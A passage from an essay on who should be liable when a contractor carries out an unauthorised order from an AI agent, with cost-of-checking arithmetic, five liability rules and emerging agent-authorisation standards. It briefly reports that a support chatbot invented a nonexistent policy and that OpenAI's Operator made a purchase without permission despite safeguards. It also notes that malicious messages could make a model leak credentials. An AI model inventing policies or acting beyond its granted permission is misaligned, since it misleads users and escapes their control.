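A better argument is that liable contractors would demand proof of authority. Deployers have little reason to supply proof while contractors accept orders without it. People commonly give agents their own passwords, according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. This is quick, but it can leave a website unable to tell the agent from its user. If contractors were liable for carrying out unauthorised orders, they would refuse orders without proof, and a deployer that wanted its scrap collected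 would have to provide it.

This argument assumes that the contractor can get reliable proof, and sometimes he can't. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how users of Cursor, an AI programming tool, wrote to customer service because they kept getting logged out. "Sam" replied that Cursor allowed only one device per subscription. Cursor had no such policy, and Sam was a chatbot. Many users cancelled their subscriptions before the company apologised. They had asked the company, as a careful contractor would. A contractor who asks whether an agent's order is genuine may also get his answer from an AI system.

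Many of the people who carry out such orders are also poor. If a court orders a worker with £2,000 to pay £100,000, the owner will get at most £2,000. Supporters of liability could reply that the law should make him buy insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such requirements can make people more careful, but can also shut out those with few assets, even from work worth doing. Insurance improves care when the insurer can see how careful its customers are, and tends to weaken it otherwise. An insurer could easily see whether a worker had scanned a permission if the scan left a record, but could not easily see whether he had thought hard about a text message.

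Opponents also worry that contractors would refuse lawful orders. One reply is that most would raise their prices instead, which would usefully make deployers with unreliable agents pay more. That holds for a contractor who deals with the same agent every week. A contractor hired for one job can't tell whether an agent is reliable, so he has to charge every deployer the same, and careful deployers end up subsidising careless ones. An employee usually can't demand higher pay for the risk at all.

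The remaining objection is that deployers would escape liability. In principle the owner could sue both the deployer and the contractor, but in practice the owner will sue whoever is easiest to find, which may be the contractor whose van was parked outside. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, distinguish two ways in which liability is weakened. A worker with £2,000 can lose no more than that. A deployer that victims can trace only one time in four pays, on average, a quarter of the harm it causes. Making the worker liable doesn't make the deployer easier to trace, and could let it escape more often if victims stop looking once they have found the worker.

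### When a check is worth making

Economists who study law would compare these arguments by the cost of preventing the loss. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that a loss should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Judge Learned Hand had applied a similar idea to carelessness in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. Under his test, a person is careless if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the chance of an accident multiplied by the loss the accident would cause.

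For someone deciding whether to check an order, the test becomes

p × H × d > c

where:

- p is the chance that the order is unauthorised
- H is the harm it would do
- d is the share of bad orders that a check catches
- c is what the check costs, including any delay.

Suppose a manufacturer is closing a factory and hires a clearance firm to get rid of the machinery. The contract lets the firm's AI agent decide which machines to scrap, but this authority ends at 6 p.m. on Friday. Nobody switches the agent off, and on Saturday morning it tells a contractor to cut up a £100,000 press that the manufacturer had decided to keep. The clearance firm is the deployer and the contractor is the downstream operator.

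The contractor doesn't know about the Friday deadline. If 1 order in 1,000 of this kind is unauthorised, and a check that costs £20 of his time catches nine out of ten bad orders, the check prevents an average of 0.001 × £100,000 × 0.9 = £90 of loss, so it is well worth making. If only 1 order in 10,000 is unauthorised, the check prevents an average of £9 of loss and is not worth £20. The check breaks even when about 1 order in 4,500 is unauthorised.

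These figures are invented, and a real contractor would have only a rough idea of p, but he can often tell when p has gone up. A working press is an odd thing to scrap, and so is anything worth fifty times the last job. If his paperwork lists Friday as the end of the agent's authority, he can tell by reading it that the order is almost certainly bad.

The cost of checking can change just as much. A check costs £20 only if somebody answers the phone. If the office is closed until Monday and a hired crane has to stand idle, the check might cost £450, which is worth paying only if more than 1 order in 200 is unauthorised.

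It is less clear who could avoid this loss most cheaply. On Friday it was the clearance firm, which could have prevented every bad order that weekend by taking a few minutes to set the agent to stop at six. Checking 50 orders would have cost the contractors £1,000. Enterprise Security Tech reports on guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, which urges organisations to keep a register of their active agents. It warns about "orphaned agents" that go on running with broad permissions when nobody is responsible for them. The agent in the example is nearly orphaned. By Saturday morning, however, the contractor may be better placed to prevent the loss, because the clearance firm's staff are at home and the contractor is standing next to the press.

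### The worker with £2,000

Now suppose the contractor is a man with a cutting torch, no insurance and £2,000 in the bank. The press is still worth £100,000, but he can't lose more than he has. The check saves him only 0.001 × £2,000 × 0.9 = £1.80, so he won't spend £20 on it, even under strict liability.

Shavell (1986) argues in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to prevent it. The contractor in this example would need at least £22,000 to lose before the check was worth his while. Real people may dread losing everything more than this calculation assumes, but he would have to dread it eleven times as much for the check to be worthwhile.

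Strict liability could even make matters worse. A firm that can afford to pay for the press would spend £20 on each check and lose another £10 per job, on average, to bad orders that its checks miss, so its price has to cover £30 for checks and losses. The worker who never checks faces an average loss of £2 per job, so he can undercut the firm by £28. The rule would therefore tend to send the work to the people least likely to check.

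### Five rules for the same Saturday

The table assumes that 1 order in 1,000 is unauthorised, that the contractor is a firm that can pay for the press, and that the manufacturer can also sue the clearance firm for leaving the agent on. If the clearance firm is bankrupt, whoever was relying on it bears the amount it should have paid.

| Rule for the contractor | Who checks | Who finally pays for the press | What contractors refuse |
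|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The contractor | The contractor | Jobs that pay too little to cover £30 of risk |
| Strict liability with indemnity from the deployer | The contractor, if the clearance firm insists | The clearance firm | Orders from deployers that may be unable to repay them |
| Duty of inquiry | The contractor | The contractor if he skipped the check, otherwise the clearance firm | Suspicious orders that nobody can confirm |
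| Liability only after notice of revocation | Nobody | The clearance firm, unless the contractor knew that the authority had ended | Orders that arrive after the notice |
| No liability | Nobody | The clearance firm | Almost nothing |

Strict liability doesn't produce more checks than a duty of inquiry. If only 1 order in 10,000 were bad, a sensible contractor would skip the check under either rule. Under strict liability he would still owe £100,000 if he carried out a bad order, even though a careful person would have done the same. He would also owe it if he had phoned to check and somebody had wrongly told him to go ahead.

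Indemnity shifts the loss to the clearance firm, which removes the contractor's reason to check. But the clearance firm would pay him £20 for a check that saves it £90, and it can make checking a condition of repayment. It is also best placed to know how often its agent goes wrong. However, the contractor has to pay the damages first. Captain Little waited years for Congress to cover his, and a small contractor could go bankrupt in that time. The worker with £2,000 could never pay the damages at all, so the manufacturer would do better to sue the clearance firm directly.

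A duty of inquiry gives a contractor a slightly stronger reason to check than strict liability does. A check removes all of his risk under a duty of inquiry, but only nine-tenths of it under strict liability, because he still pays for the bad orders it misses. A rich firm would check under either rule, since the check costs £20 and saves it £100 under a duty of inquiry or £90 under strict liability. A contractor with £21,000 to lose would check only under a duty of inquiry, where he would save £21 instead of £18.90. The worker with £2,000 would not check under either rule. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, explains that the two rules give different incentives when the person who does the harm can't pay in full.

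The main difficulty with a duty of inquiry is that a court judges the order after the press is in pieces. By then everyone knows the order was bad, and every odd detail looks like a warning. Legislators could reduce this problem by saying in advance which checks are enough. Haykel discusses offering AI companies immunity in return for outside audits and disclosure. Legislators could offer contractors a similar bargain, in which anyone who checked a signed permission and kept the record would not be liable.

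The notice rule works well when someone cancels an agent's authority, because it gives them a reason to tell people, which takes only an email. The rule is harder to apply when authority expires, as it did on Friday. If the expiry date was in the contractor's paperwork, he had a kind of notice, but if it was only in the clearance firm's settings, he had none. The rule also protects a contractor who scraps the press for a fraudster's agent, because that agent never had authority that could be revoked. And it gives contractors a reason to avoid reading messages that might tell them an agent's authority has ended.

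If downstream operators were never liable, a contractor who had read the Friday deadline could take his fee and cut up the press anyway. Even someone who thinks deployers should nearly always pay would find that hard to defend.

The best rule for this example seems to be a duty of inquiry, with indemnity for a contractor who made the check and still had to pay. The contractor would check when it was worthwhile, and the clearance firm, which could have stopped the agent on Friday, would bear the remaining loss. If the clearance firm had gone bankrupt, the manufacturer would still be uncompensated. Haykel's report also covers no-fault schemes, which compensate victims without deciding who was to blame. Such a scheme could compensate the manufacturer, but the clearance firm would have less reason to switch its agent off unless careless deployers paid more into the scheme.

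### Making the check cheaper

All these results depend on a check costing £20. If the contractor could instead scan a code on his phone, at a cost of about 10p in time, the check would be worth making if more than 1 order in 900,000 was unauthorised. Under strict liability or a duty of inquiry, even the worker with £2,000 would check, because he would spend 10p to save about £1.80. Lowering the cost of checking therefore does more to get workers who can't pay full damages to check than any choice among the five rules.

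The technical pieces mostly exist, and *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to combine them for AI agents. The draft is about software checking other software, but the same steps could run behind a contractor's phone app.

The manufacturer issues a signed permission, a digital record much like a payment mandate, that lets a particular agent order particular machines scrapped. The signature lets anyone confirm who issued it. In the draft, the record identifies both the agent and the person or system it acts for. The language model itself must never have access to the agent's credentials, because a malicious message could cause it to reveal them.

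Under the draft, every credential must have an expiry time, and most should be short-lived. A permission that ran out at 6 p.m. on Friday would fail on Saturday morning even if nobody had cancelled it. Short lifetimes also limit the damage when a permission ends early. If a company cancels an agent's authority at noon and the agent's credentials last ten minutes, one issued at 11:59 would still be accepted at 12:05, but not at 12:10.

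For longer-lasting permissions, the contractor's app can check a revocation list, which records cancelled permissions, or ask the issuer's server directly. The draft also describes alerts sent when someone withdraws a permission, after which recipients must stop relying on any saved copy. These methods work only if the manufacturer tells the server about the cancellation and the server is running at the weekend.

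**A human contact.** Some orders are expensive or irreversible enough to need a person's answer, so the contractor must know whom to ask. Riedl and Desai point out that computer scientists have mostly thought about an agent and its user, and neglected outsiders who need to know whom the agent represents. A name and a weekend phone number on each order would help. The draft suggests sending approval requests to the user's phone, separately from the agent. It does not accept the agent's interface as enough evidence that the user agreed, much as agency law gives no weight to an agent's own assurances. Experience supports this caution. Haykel recounts that OpenAI's Operator agent bought the $31 eggs without asking, despite safeguards designed to stop it from buying anything without permission.

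Asking a person for approval too often makes the answer less useful. NIST warns of "consent fatigue", in which people who get constant requests click "allow" to keep the work moving. If the manager approves four bad orders out of five, a check on the press prevents only £20 of loss, which is no more than the check costs. It would be better to ask only about the press and let the agent scrap the broken chairs without asking.

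Good permissions could also reveal too much. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026), a digital identity specialist, worries that permissions may expose what a person wants and the limits she is working under. A seller who can read that an agent may spend £10,000 has reason to charge £10,000, but he needs to know only whether the agent may make this purchase. Flanagan also notes that a service can establish that an agent has authority without learning who gave it, though the contractor would probably still want a name in case he had to claim an indemnity.

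None of these measures catches a genuine permission that is wrong. If the manufacturer itself had put the press on the scrap list by mistake, the signature would be valid, the date would be right, and the person on the phone would probably check the same list.

### Where the standards stand

By December 2026 a company could do a good deal to control its own agents, but a contractor had few standard ways to check someone else's. NIST's August post says that existing tools can already give an agent narrow, short-lived permissions inside a company. One of them is OAuth, which lets an app read your calendar without learning your password. The post describes consumer uses as harder because companies can't control the agents their customers bring. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that works on sign-in standards, is in the early stages of looking at credentials that would tie an agent to its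 user.

NIST's own project started with the easier cases. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked the public how an agent could prove its authority to perform a specific action, which is what the scrap contractor needs to know. But they left external agents from untrusted sources out of the first phase, and to the contractor, the clearance firm's agent is one of those. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and NIST is planning a demonstration project. In September, NIST (2026) also finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens, the digital passes that software presents to get into a service. These should make a valid permission harder to steal, but they don't help anyone judge whether the person who granted it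 had the right to.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on the same problem. One of its working groups has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version. Adoption means the group will develop the text, not that it has agreed on a standard. The OAuth group spent several meetings in September on whether its old assumptions still hold when software acts with little human involvement. Flanagan's *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (2026) cautions that the proposals the group discussed are at different stages and that discussion does not make them standards.

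Governments have the same difficulty with their own agents. In August Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, called for digital IDs for AI agents and said that the government had no unified system for identifying them across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

A court that imposed a duty of inquiry today could therefore reasonably expect the scrap contractor to verify a signed permission only if the clearance firm had given him one and a way to read it. It could still expect him to read his paperwork and to call the manufacturer, on a number he had found himself, before cutting up a £100,000 press.
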